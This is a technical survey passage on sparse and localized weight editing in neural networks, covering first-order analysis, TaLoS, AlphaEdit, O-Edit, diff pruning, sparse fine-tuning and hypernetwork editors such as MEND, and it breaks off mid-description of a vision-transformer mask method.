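Let $f(x')$ be one of the model's outputs on an unrelated input $x'$, such as its score for "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France. The edit adds $\delta_j$ to each weight $j$ in the selected set $S$. For small changes,

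$$f_e(x') - f_0(x') \;\approx\; \sum_{j\in S} \delta_j\, g'_j$$

where $g'_j$ is the slope of $f(x')$ with respect to weight $j$. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a straight-line function of the weights.

The argument for sparse edits is that weights outside the mask contribute nothing to the sum, however much the output on $x'$ depends on them. But a selected weight also contributes nothing if its slope on $x'$ is zero, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. Changing one weight can therefore disturb the output on $x'$ far more than changing every weight, which may leave it unchanged.

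### A toy model with three weights

Suppose a model has three weights. The output on the edit input has slopes $(2, 1, 1)$, the output on another input has slopes $(0, 1, 1)$, and the edit must raise its own output by $c$. Here are four ways to do it:

| Edit | Change | Weights changed | L2 norm | Shift on the other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense change | $(c/3,\ c/6,\ c/6)$ | 3 | $0.41c$ | $c/3$ |
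| Weight 1 only | $(c/2,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 1 | $0.50c$ | 0 |
| Weight 2 only | $(0,\ c,\ 0)$ | 1 | $1.00c$ | $c$ |
| Weight 3 only | $(0,\ 0,\ c)$ | 1 | $1.00c$ | $c$ |

The L0 penalty is the same for all three single-weight edits, so it does not favour weight 1. Yet changing weight 1 leaves the output for the other input unchanged, while changing weight 2 shifts it three times as far as the dense edit does. Picking one of the three weights at random gives an average shift of $2c/3$, twice that of the dense edit.

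A limit on the L2 norm would favour weight 1 over the other two, but this is the right choice only by luck. If the other input had slopes $(1, 0, 0)$, changing weight 1 would shift it by $c/2$ and changing weight 2 would not shift it at all. Choosing correctly therefore requires some information about the other input, which control inputs provide during training. A penalty on changes in their outputs discourages changing weight 2 in the table above and weight 1 in the reversed case.

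A sparse edit can also have too little effect on paraphrases of the edit input. Suppose a paraphrase has slopes $(1, 2, 2)$ and its output should also rise by $c$. The dense edit achieves this, but changing weight 1 alone raises the output by only $c/2$, because the output depends mostly on the other two weights. De Cao and colleagues' one-layer edits on fact-checking fit this pattern, since they preserved more of the model's other predictions but carried over to fewer paraphrases.

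### Fewer weights, larger changes

If an edit changes $k$ weights by at most $\mu$ each, and the output on another input has a slope no steeper than $\eta$ with respect to each of those weights, then the output on that input shifts by at most $k\mu\eta$. This bound seems to favour a small $k$.

But the edit still has to change the output on its own input by $c$. If $G$ is the steepest slope among the selected weights on that input, then $k\mu$ must be at least $c/G$, so the bound can't fall below $c\,\eta/G$. This minimum does not depend explicitly on $k$, because halving $k$ means roughly doubling $\mu$. For a given $c$, it depends on $\eta/G$, which compares how strongly the selected weights affect the other input with how strongly they affect the edit input.

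For the same reason, a random mask over a large network should do about as well as no mask. The smallest dense edit shifts the other output by

$$c\,\frac{\sum_j g_j g'_j}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

where $g_j$ is the slope on the edit input. A random mask with a density of 1% keeps about 1% of each sum, so the ratio barely changes, unless a handful of weights dominate the sums. This is why random-mask controls, like the one in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, matter so much.

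With a random mask at 1% density, each selected weight has to move about 100 times as far as in the dense edit, and the L2 norm of the whole change grows about tenfold. The first-order approximation is less accurate for larger changes because the slopes change as the weights move.

Adding one term to the toy model shows this. Let all three weights start at zero, and let the other output be $w_2 + w_3 + w_1^2$. Its slopes at the start are still $(0, 1, 1)$. For a small edit, $c = 0.1$, changing weight 1 alone shifts the other output by 0.0025, compared with 0.034 for the dense edit. For a large edit, $c = 3$, the shifts are 2.25 for weight 1 alone and 2 for the dense edit. The sparse edit now does slightly more damage, although its shift is zero to first order.

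The MLP matrix $W$ outputs $Wk$, which is linear in $W$, and column $j$ of $W$ is multiplied by entry $j$ of the key $k$. If that entry is zero on every token of $x'$, an edit can change column $j$ by any amount without affecting $x'$. In GPT-2, key entries are rarely exactly zero, so changing a column usually has some effect on $Wk$ for $x'$, and that effect grows in proportion to the change.

### TaLoS: editing the least sensitive weights

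Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, turn the first-order argument into a method called TaLoS. They work on task arithmetic, where each edit targets a whole skill instead of a single fact. A task vector is the weights of a model fine-tuned on one task minus the original weights. Adding several task vectors to the original model should give it all the corresponding skills, and subtracting one should remove that skill.

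To first order, a task vector leaves other tasks unaffected only if its dot product with the model's gradient is zero on every input from those tasks. Checking this directly would require data from all the other tasks, which someone fine-tuning alone doesn't have. Iurada and colleagues therefore looked for weights that matter little to any task.

They found some evidence that such weights exist. They ranked a model's weights by sensitivity on one task and deleted the least sensitive 10%, and the model kept its accuracy on the other tasks. Adding random noise to those weights instead of deleting them gave similar results. They also measured the overlap between the least sensitive 10% for pairs of tasks, dividing the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was above 0.7 for a small image model but only 0.3 to 0.5 for T5-Small, a small text model. It would be about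 0.05 for two random sets. In larger models, the tasks shared more of these weights.

TaLoS builds its mask in three steps:

1. Run the original model on examples from the task, sample an output from its predictions, and compute the slope of that output's log-probability for each weight. The average squared slope is the weight's sensitivity. (Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from averaging out.)
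2. Freeze the most sensitive weights over several rounds, until only the desired share is left. Four rounds of about ten batches each were enough.
3. Fine-tune on the task, multiplying the gradient by the mask.

The ranking determines the mask and the user sets its density, so the method uses no L0 penalty or trained gate. The best densities were between 1% and 10% of the weights, with the embedding and output layers always frozen.

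Iurada and colleagues tested TaLoS on three CLIP image models (the ViT columns below), with eight tasks, and on three T5 text models, with seven. The table gives average accuracy after adding all the task vectors to one model:

| Method | ViT-B/32 (image) | ViT-B/16 (image) | ViT-L/14 (image) | T5-Small (text) | T5-Base (text) | T5-Large (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 71.25 | 72.85 | 86.09 | 65.04 | 74.20 | 75.37 |
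| DARE (random mask) | 70.88 | 73.08 | 85.95 | 63.89 | 74.26 | 76.20 |
| LoTA (task-specific weights) | 64.94 | 79.11 | 87.66 | 64.21 | 74.31 | 75.84 |
| TaLoS (least sensitive weights) | 79.67 | 82.60 | 88.37 | 65.04 | 75.93 | 79.07 |

DARE comes close to a random-mask control. It takes a finished task vector, deletes random entries and scales up the rest to compensate. To first order, this leaves the average shift on every input unchanged, and DARE's accuracy indeed stays within 1.2 points of full fine-tuning on all six models. DARE isn't a perfect control for TaLoS, because it applies its mask after training, while TaLoS applies its mask before.

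LoTA also fine-tunes through a mask, with a density chosen from the same range of candidates, but it selects weights that are important for the task. Its results range from 6 points below full fine-tuning to 6 points above. TaLoS matches full fine-tuning on T5-Small and beats it on the other five models. All three masked methods are sparse, so TaLoS's lead is more likely due to its choice of weights than to sparsity.

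TaLoS was also better at removing one task while largely preserving another. Iurada and colleagues subtracted as much of a task vector as they could while the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on the target task fell from 47.72% to 11.03% with TaLoS, compared with 24.04% for full fine-tuning and 21.09% for LoTA. On T5-Large, it fell from 51.71% to 37.20% with TaLoS and 41.54% with full fine-tuning. The language result is weaker evidence of locality because the unedited model scored only 45.70% on the control task, RTE. RTE is a two-way choice, so the model started below chance and had little accuracy to lose.

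Single-task accuracy, however, fell slightly as the mask got sparser. Merging worked best at a density of about 10% and got slightly worse below that. This fits the bound above. Weights with little effect on other tasks tend to have little effect on the new task too, so $G$ falls along with $\eta$. TaLoS relies on the combined effect of many such weights.

Iurada and colleagues also tested the first-order approximation by comparing the accuracy of each fine-tuned image model with that of its linear approximation around the original weights. With TaLoS, the two were close on most tasks. The exceptions were traffic signs and two sets of digits, which they suspect differed too much from what the model had learned in pre-training. The same may be true of an edit that inserts a false fact, but they did not test edits of single facts.

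### AlphaEdit: constraining the direction

A mask restricts which weights may change. An edit can instead change every weight if the changes are chosen together so that their effects on other inputs cancel out.

Suppose the other input in the toy model has slopes $(1, 1, 1)$. Then no single-weight edit spares it, because changing weight 1 shifts its output by $c/2$, and changing weight 2 or 3 shifts it by $c$. But the dense change $(c,\ -c/2,\ -c/2)$ raises the edit output by $2c - c/2 - c/2 = c$ and shifts the other output by $c - c/2 - c/2 = 0$. The two-weight change $(c, -c, 0)$ works as well. In general, a mask over $k$ weights gives $k$ degrees of freedom. The edit uses one, and the rest can cancel the first-order shift on up to $k-1$ control inputs, so a mask that is too sparse may leave too few to cancel the shifts on all of them.

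Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, apply this idea to the matrix $W$ that ROME and MEMIT edit. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. These stand for the knowledge to preserve. The null space of $K_0$ contains the directions perpendicular to all of those keys. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto this space. For any change $\Delta$,

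$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

because $PK_0 = 0$. The editor then looks for the $\Delta$ that best fits the new facts, with extra terms that keep the change small and protect earlier edits. As with MEMIT, there is a closed-form solution.

This condition is exact however large $\Delta$ is, because $Wk$ is linear in $W$, whereas TaLoS's condition is an approximation for small changes. It also does not require sparsity, and a projected change will usually alter every weight in the matrix.

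The equation depends on a null space existing, but in practice there hardly is one, because with 100,000 keys almost every direction has some key pointing slightly along it. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as empty if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$, which measures how much the keys point that way, is at most 0.01. An edit along these directions can still slightly change the outputs for preserved keys.

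After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, AlphaEdit had much better scores than MEMIT on LLaMA3 (8 billion parameters), but it did not leave neighbouring facts intact:

| Model | Neighbourhood score before | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 89.48 | 51.56 | 67.88 | 98.90 |
| GPT-J | 83.11 | 63.64 | 75.48 | 99.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.53 | 60.50 | 66.39 | 99.50 |

The proof that preserved knowledge does not change covers only the sampled keys, up to the cut-off. Prompts about neighbouring subjects may well produce other keys, which could help explain the 22-point loss on LLaMA3. These figures also include collisions between 2,000 successive edits, so they overstate the damage from a single edit.

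Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the neighbourhood scores on all three models, including 68.96 on LLaMA3. On the smaller Llama3.2-1B, the score fell from 85.12 to 59.97. They point out that the guarantee also assumes the editor has found the right key for the subject, and that AlphaEdit computes the null space once, from a fixed sample. In their longer runs, performance degraded after about 5,000 edits.

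Sometimes no weight change can make the edit without affecting the other input. If the other input's slopes were $(4, 2, 2)$, double those of the edit input, any change that raised the edit output by $c$ would raise the other by $2c$. No mask could prevent this, and projecting out the other input would leave only changes that have no effect on the edit output. In *AlphaEdit+*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues find that AlphaEdit struggles when new knowledge conflicts with preserved knowledge, and they relax the null-space constraint to address this.

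### O-Edit: updates at right angles

The update that ROME or MEMIT makes for one fact is a column vector times a row vector. The row determines which keys trigger the update, and the column is the vector that it then adds to the output. AlphaEdit constrains the row so that preserved keys trigger almost nothing. *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) instead constrains the column to be orthogonal to the directions that earlier edits wrote to and to those that matter most for predicting Wikipedia text. Cai and Cao estimate the Wikipedia directions from the gradient of the loss on that text.

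O-Edit's protection is therefore less direct. An unrelated key can still trigger the update and change the layer's output, but the change is at right angles to the directions in which the loss is steepest, so to first order it should do little harm. O-Edit encourages this with a penalty during the search for the new value. The variant O-Edit+ enforces it by subtracting from the finished update any part that lies along those directions.

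Cai and Cao also tested whether simply making the update smaller would do as well. They took MEMIT's updates to Mistral-7B and shrank them in several ways, until the norm of the total update was close to O-Edit+'s. These are the CounterFact scores after 500 edits, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Update | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 168 |
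| MEMIT with random entries at zero | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 102 |
| MEMIT times a constant below 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 102 |
| MEMIT minus random directions | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 109 |
| O-Edit+ | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 109 |

Setting random entries to zero makes the update sparse, but it scored the same as scaling down every entry, except for a 0.01 difference in generalisation. The benefit therefore came from the smaller norm. Removing random directions was no better, so a constraint on direction also depends on choosing the right directions. After 1,500 edits, locality was 0.04 with random zeros and 0.53 with O-Edit+.

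This is good evidence against sparsity for its own sake. It is weaker evidence about the choice between masks and directions, because Cai and Cao compared well-chosen directions with badly chosen masks. The advantage also varied by model. On Llama3-8B, O-Edit+ had a locality of only 0.28 after 1,500 edits, compared with 0.05 for MEMIT.

### Dimensional collapse

All of these methods assume that a small enough change inside the network has a small effect on other inputs. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a small, localised change can be large relative to the signal the network normally carries in some directions.

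They ran 100,000 text samples through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the vectors that each MLP outputs, which have 4,096 entries. A singular value decomposition of these vectors finds 4,096 perpendicular directions and a singular value $\sigma_k$ for each, which measures how much the vectors vary along it. With $n$ samples, the typical variation is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the vector by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative change is

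$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 10, the largest singular value is 302.6 and the smallest is $7.55\times10^{-6}$. A shift of 0.001 is about a thousandth of the typical variation along the strongest direction, but about 42,000 times the typical variation along the weakest. Ren and colleagues call this unevenness dimensional collapse. They suggest that large relative changes distort the vectors that later layers receive, and that repeated edits worsen the distortion.

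A sparse mask does not obviously protect against this. Changing one weight of $W$ changes one entry of the output vector, but the weak directions generally involve all 4,096 entries. Shifting one entry by 0.01 typically moves the vector by about 0.00016 along each direction, thousands of times the normal variation along the weakest one.

The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- The singular values are very uneven, with a tail of weak directions.
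- A single edit is small enough for a first-order approximation.
- The directions themselves stay roughly the same after an edit.

The central theorem adds little, since it follows from dividing by a small $\sigma_k$. It matters more whether the weak directions affect the model's behaviour, which Ren and colleagues explicitly do not assume. One reason to doubt that they do is that typical variation along the weakest direction in layer 10 is only about $2.4\times10^{-8}$, which may be little more than rounding error.

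In their measurements, $R_k$ exceeded 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in most of the listed layers after a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The average $R_k$ in layer 5 was 339, but nearly all of that came from one of the 4,096 directions, where $R_k$ reached 1.38 million. The other directions averaged roughly 1 to 3.

Some of the figures also suggest a problem with the measurement. In layer 30, the average size of the change was 9.00 for all three editors, and their averages in layers 10 to 25 matched to two decimal places. Three different editors are unlikely to disturb a model by the same amount. The averages then fell to between 0.03 and 0.53 in layer 31.

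The assumption of stable directions has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues compared the 2,000 strongest directions in layer 30 before and after AlphaEdit's edits, using a score where 1 means full agreement. The score was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. Edits accumulate, so it is hard to see why the second would undo the effect of the first. The score for the ten strongest directions was much steadier, staying at 0.999 or above for the first 20 edits and falling only to 0.962 after all the edits.

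Ren and colleagues also correlated the median $R_k$ with the quality of the edited model as edits accumulated. The rank correlation with locality was −0.91 for ROME and −0.73 for MEMIT, but 0.03 for AlphaEdit. The ROME and MEMIT results are weak evidence that a higher $R_k$ causes the damage, because more edits both raise $R_k$ and damage the model. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory".

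Their behavioural tests don't depend on any of this. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, the unedited model had a locality score of 15.5 out of 100. After a single edit, the score was 3.0 with ROME and 13.5 with AlphaEdit. A retrieval method that puts the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, kept the score at 15.5.

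## Learning a sparse change together with its mask

TaLoS ranks the weights by a fixed rule and chooses its mask before fine-tuning begins. With an L0 penalty, the mask and the new weight values can be learned together during training. Guo and colleagues gave the first full account of this approach for a pretrained language model with their method, diff pruning.

### Diff pruning

The method writes the change to the weights as a product:

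$$\delta = z \odot w$$

Here $w$ holds a candidate change for every weight and $z$ holds a gate for every weight. The pretrained weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + z\odot w)\big] + \lambda\sum_i P(z_i \neq 0)$$

over the candidate changes and the gates' $\log\alpha$ values. The gates follow the hard concrete distribution with a temperature of 1 and a stretch from −1.5 to 1.5. Because this stretch is symmetric, the probability that a gate is non-zero is simply $\text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)$.

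If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $i$, then the gradient is $z_i g_i$ for the value $w_i$ and $w_i g_i$ for the gate $z_i$. A value therefore gets no gradient from the loss while its gate is closed, and a gate gets none while its value is zero. Guo and colleagues start every value at 0, so that training begins from the unmodified model. They start every gate at $\log\alpha = 5$, where it is exactly 1 on 97% of draws. At the first step, the loss therefore changes only the values. After that, it can keep a gate open if the gate's value helps, while the penalty pushes every gate toward closing.

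In a second version, each weight matrix or bias vector also has its own gate, which makes 393 groups in BERT-large. The change to weight $i$ in group $j$ is then $z_i\, z^{(j)} w_i$. For each weight, the penalty adds the probability that the weight's gate is open times the probability that its group's gate is open. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the weight adds 0.4 to the expected count. Closing a group's gate removes every change in that group, but individual weights can still stay unchanged when it is open. On average, the grouped version left 28.1% of the groups untouched, compared with 6.3% for the ungrouped version.

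After training, a single random draw fixes the gates. In the grouped version, this left between 0.6% and 3.3% of BERT-large's weights changed, depending on the task. To meet a fixed limit of 0.5%, Guo and colleagues rank the entries of $\delta$ by absolute value, which the L0 penalty is designed to ignore. They keep the largest, set the rest to zero and train the kept entries for another three to five passes through the data.

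### What each part contributes

Guo and colleagues compared these versions on the GLUE test sets:

| Method | Share of weights changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.6 |
| Last layer only | 3.8% | 68.2 |
| Largest changes from full fine-tuning | 0.5% | 75.5 |
| Diff pruning, ungrouped | 0.5% | 79.4 |
| Diff pruning, grouped | 0.5% | 80.6 |

The 75.5 comes from an ablation without a learned mask, which fine-tunes all the weights, keeps the largest 0.5% of the changes and trains those again. Most of the drop in score came from a few tasks. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, the ablation scored 51.2, compared with 60.5 for ungrouped diff pruning. On MNLI, a much larger dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 84.9, compared with 85.7.

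Other ablations used the validation sets. The final cut by size hardly changed the average, which was 84.9 without it and 84.8 with it. Leaving out the extra training on the fixed mask lowered the score from 84.9 to 81.4, presumably because the values had trained with gates that changed at every step. The grouped version still scored 84.5 at a density of 0.25%, but only 82.5 at 0.1%.

The position of the changes mattered too. Changing 0.5% of the weights throughout the network worked far better than changing 3.8% in one place, and restricting diff pruning to the fully connected layers after attention gave much worse results. The table shows that learning a mask beats ranking changes by size, but not how much either method improves on a random mask, because the baselines did not include one.

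These scores don't measure locality, because they all come from the task the model was trained on. Guo and colleagues didn't need to measure it, since their system keeps the original weights and adds a task's change only when performing that task. Each change takes 13.6 megabytes of storage, compared with 1,297 megabytes for a full copy of the model.

### Freezing layers and deleting weights

Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, looked for good fine-tuned models close to the original BERT-base, which has 109 million weights. They found that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights very little. The fine-tuned weights were at an angular distance of at most 0.027 from the original, on a scale where two unrelated sets of weights are 0.5 apart. But a change this small can still have a large L0 norm, because it can alter most of the weights.

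To find models close in L0, they froze the parts that seemed least sensitive to fine-tuning: the word embeddings, the last two layers and one of the attention matrices in every layer. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, training the remaining 66 million weights gave a score of 88.7, compared with 89.4 for training all of them. They call this "L0-close" fine-tuning, but it leaves 60% of the weights free to change, 120 times the share that diff pruning changes.

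They also trained binary masks that multiply the pretrained weights, using a straight-through gradient and no L0 penalty. The mask's starting values largely determined its final density. Setting between 1% and 40% of the weights to zero was enough for the model to perform the GLUE tasks with little loss. Each task also had a small trainable output layer, but training that layer alone had failed, so most of the improvement came from zeroing weights.

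Deleting 1% of the weights is a sparse change like those in diff pruning, except that weight $i$ can only change by $-\theta_i$. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found good masks at every density in this range. If so many different changes can produce the same task behaviour, success on the task gives little basis for choosing among them. The later *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns a binary mask over an already fine-tuned language model, again to improve task performance.

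### Masks that protect weights

A mask can also mark the weights that an edit must leave alone. *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer* (Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu, 2023) tests this on the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The dataset contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The classifier learns one style (the source) and then another (the target), and the aim is to keep its accuracy on the source.

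A binary mask identifies the weights that the source needs. It is trained to delete as many weights as possible while keeping source accuracy high. The surviving weights are then frozen, and the others learn the target style. Unlike diff pruning's penalty, which limits how many weights change, this penalty limits how many are protected. If 10% of the layer survives, the next round of training can change the other 90%.

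Unlike diff pruning, this method uses data about the behaviour it is meant to preserve. When fine-tuning started from the trained weights, source accuracy was 0.9 to 5.7 percentage points higher than without a mask, depending on the source style, but target accuracy was 2.9 to 5.4 points lower. Khanna and colleagues did not test freezing random weights, which would probably also reduce both forgetting and learning. Training the mask also shows only that the model can handle the source when the unprotected weights are zero, but fine-tuning may give those weights large new values that interfere with the source.

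### Sparse fine-tuning of large language models

Each training step of diff pruning took 1.5 to 2 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. For larger models, later methods mostly dropped the gates. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) keeps a short list of the weights being changed and alternates between updating their values, dropping some weights from the list and adding others. Gates for single weights are still feasible in large models. In *LEAP*, Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues (2026) trained them on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but used them to delete 50% or 60% of the weights rather than to choose which to update.

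The simplest recent methods choose the mask by a rule. Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, compared several rules on arithmetic, with the same number of trainable parameters for each mask and for LoRA. These are the average accuracies:

| Weights trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| LoRA (added parameters) | 61.1 | 73.2 |
| Largest gradients | 45.8 | 76.3 |
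| Random | 54.1 | 77.8 |
| Smallest weights | 59.3 | 79.0 |
| Smallest weight times input | 55.5 | 72.7 |

On both models, a random mask did better than picking the weights with the largest gradients. On the larger model, the random mask also beat full fine-tuning, so the advantage of sparse training there did not depend on finding the right weights. Each figure comes from one random seed and is the better of two training lengths, so gaps of a point or two could be noise. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) found a similar order on a sentiment task with BERT-base, where training small weights worked best, followed by random weights and then large ones.

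Those comparisons measure only performance on the trained task. Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, also measured forgetting. They taught SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to recognise handwritten digits presented as rows of numbers. Their method trains a dense change, prunes it, resets the surviving entries to their starting values and repeats the cycle until 3.46% of the entries remain. The model showed no significant forgetting on two common-sense benchmarks. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 40.7% with the dense change and recovered as the change became sparser, reaching 45.1% after the third round of pruning.

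Although a random mask of the same final density caused about as little forgetting, this looks like a benefit of sparsity. With only one run per setting, however, the 3-point drop may be noise. The method also caused less forgetting than QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights to 4 bits. That comparison is hard to interpret because the compression had lowered the GSM8K score from 43.7% to 19.9% before training.

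Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, also learn a mask, but it covers attention heads and MLP neurons and is learned before the model is changed. They find the token at which a model's solution to a maths problem goes wrong, then train a mask that doubles the output of selected components. This training raises the right token's score relative to the wrong token's, with an L1 penalty on the mask. Fine-tuning then updates only the selected components. Accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems, rose by up to 11.4 points, with updates to as few as 1.59% of the components. Scores on three benchmarks of general knowledge and truthfulness changed little. This is better evidence about side effects than a GLUE score, though a stable benchmark average can hide changes in individual answers.

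### Sparsity without a penalty

Some fine-tuning appears to change few weights even when nothing encourages it to. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores or preferences for its answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts, left 6% to 15% unchanged.

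The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. The updates were sparse but had almost full rank, whereas ROME's update is dense and has rank one. Mukherjee and colleagues then turned the changed weights into a mask, went back to the starting model and repeated the training on those weights alone. Average test scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than with full training for the two algorithms they tried. The masked and fully trained models had matching weights in 94.0% and 90.5% of positions, but most of that agreement is automatic, because the weights outside the mask have their original values in both models.

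They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on texts the model already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar texts left only about 7% unchanged.

Number format is a large part of the explanation. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights get a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% are unchanged after rounding to bfloat16. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02 that is about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003, so the change could take about 26 steps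 in the same direction. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up.

Two experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning in 32-bit precision and got models that performed identically, with no sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also criticise Mukherjee and colleagues for counting any difference up to $10^{-5}$ as no change. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so the count misses real changes. With a tolerance that scales with the weight, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6% to 18.8%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged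 weights falls as reinforcement learning continues.

Rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes tend to fall on the same weights across runs. *The Path Not Taken* compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. This is the same overlap measure that Iurada and colleagues used for TaLoS.

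Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities better because it changes fewer weights. The 32-bit result counts against this, since the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same. Shenfeld and colleagues confirm that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but they trace the difference to how much fine-tuning changes the model's outputs on the new task, measured as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' output probabilities. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. The L1 size of the weight change explained only 34% in the image network.

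The choice of weights still affects the result. *The Path Not Taken* also ran reinforcement learning with fixed masks. Training only the "principal" weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, gave markedly worse accuracy and KL divergence. Training only small weights outside that set closely followed the course of full training.

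## Predicting a mask for each new error

Diff pruning learns one mask for a task from a whole dataset, but an edit often starts from a single error. One example gives little indication of which weights to change so that similar errors are also corrected. A second network can help if it first trains on many practice errors and then chooses the weights to change for each new one. KnowledgeEditor and MEND, the two best-known editors that use a second network, mainly learn what change to make, while a later method for image classifiers learns which weights to change.

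### Learning what to change

KnowledgeEditor is the hypernetwork that De Cao and colleagues trained to keep a model's outputs on control inputs close to the original. For each edit, it reads the question, the old answer and the new one, and computes a change for every weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W = s\,\big(A \odot \nabla_W L + B\big)$$

The number $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and can almost switch off the edit to a whole matrix. $A$ and $B$ are rank-one matrices, so the hypernetwork has to output only a few vectors per matrix. $A$ acts as a soft mask on the gradient of the new answer's loss. A version without the gradient trained far too slowly.

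De Cao and colleagues did not pick layers for KnowledgeEditor in advance. The largest updates fell on the query and key matrices of attention, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The gradients were largest elsewhere, in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer, so the hypernetwork had learned to do more than follow the gradient. But the entries of $A$ are almost never exactly zero, and $B$ adds another change, so the L0 norm of the update stays close to the total number of weights.

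Adding paraphrases to the training data made the edits generalise better without reducing locality. On fact-checking, the share of paraphrases that received the new verdict rose from 82.69% to 95.25%, and the share of other predictions that stayed the same went from 98.14% to 98.55%.

MEND, the editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, needs its weights chosen beforehand. In GPT-style models these were the MLP matrices of the last three layers. For a single token, the gradient of such a matrix is a column vector $d$ times a row vector $u^\top$, where $u$ is the matrix's input and $d$ is the slope of the loss with respect to its output. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million gradient entries, but 20,000 numbers describe them all. A small network turns $u$ and $d$ into new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde d$, and the edit is

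$$W \leftarrow W - a\,\tilde d\,\tilde u^{\top}$$

with a learned step size $a$ for each matrix. For several tokens, MEND adds up the products. Its training loss is

$$0.1\,L_{edit} + L_{loc}$$

where $L_{edit}$ is the loss on a rewording of the edited input, and $L_{loc}$ is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs on a random control input.

MEND worked on much larger models than KnowledgeEditor did. On BART-base (139 million parameters), both had an edit success of 0.98, a score that covers the edited input and its rewordings. On T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), MEND scored 0.89 and KnowledgeEditor 0.04. However, the comparison restricted every editor to the same matrices, so KnowledgeEditor could not spread an edit over the rest of the network as it otherwise could.

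MEND's edits can change answers to related questions that should stay the same. After an edit to make a small T5 model name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, the model also named him as the vice president. The MEND paper attributes such errors to its random control inputs, which are too easy because they rarely resemble the edited question.

### Learning where to change

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* uses its hypernetwork only to choose which weights to edit. Ordinary fine-tuning then computes the change. The main model is ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights. It cuts an image into patches and passes them through 12 transformer layers, much as a language model processes tokens.

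Training has two nested loops. The inner loop rehearses an edit. It starts from $\delta_0 = 0$ and fine-tunes the classifier through the mask $m$ for $T$ steps:

$$\delta_t = \delta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta + m\odot\delta_{t-1})$$

The outer loop then adjusts the hypernetwork $g_\psi$, which produced the mask from the image $x$, so that the rehearsed edit succeeds with few weights:

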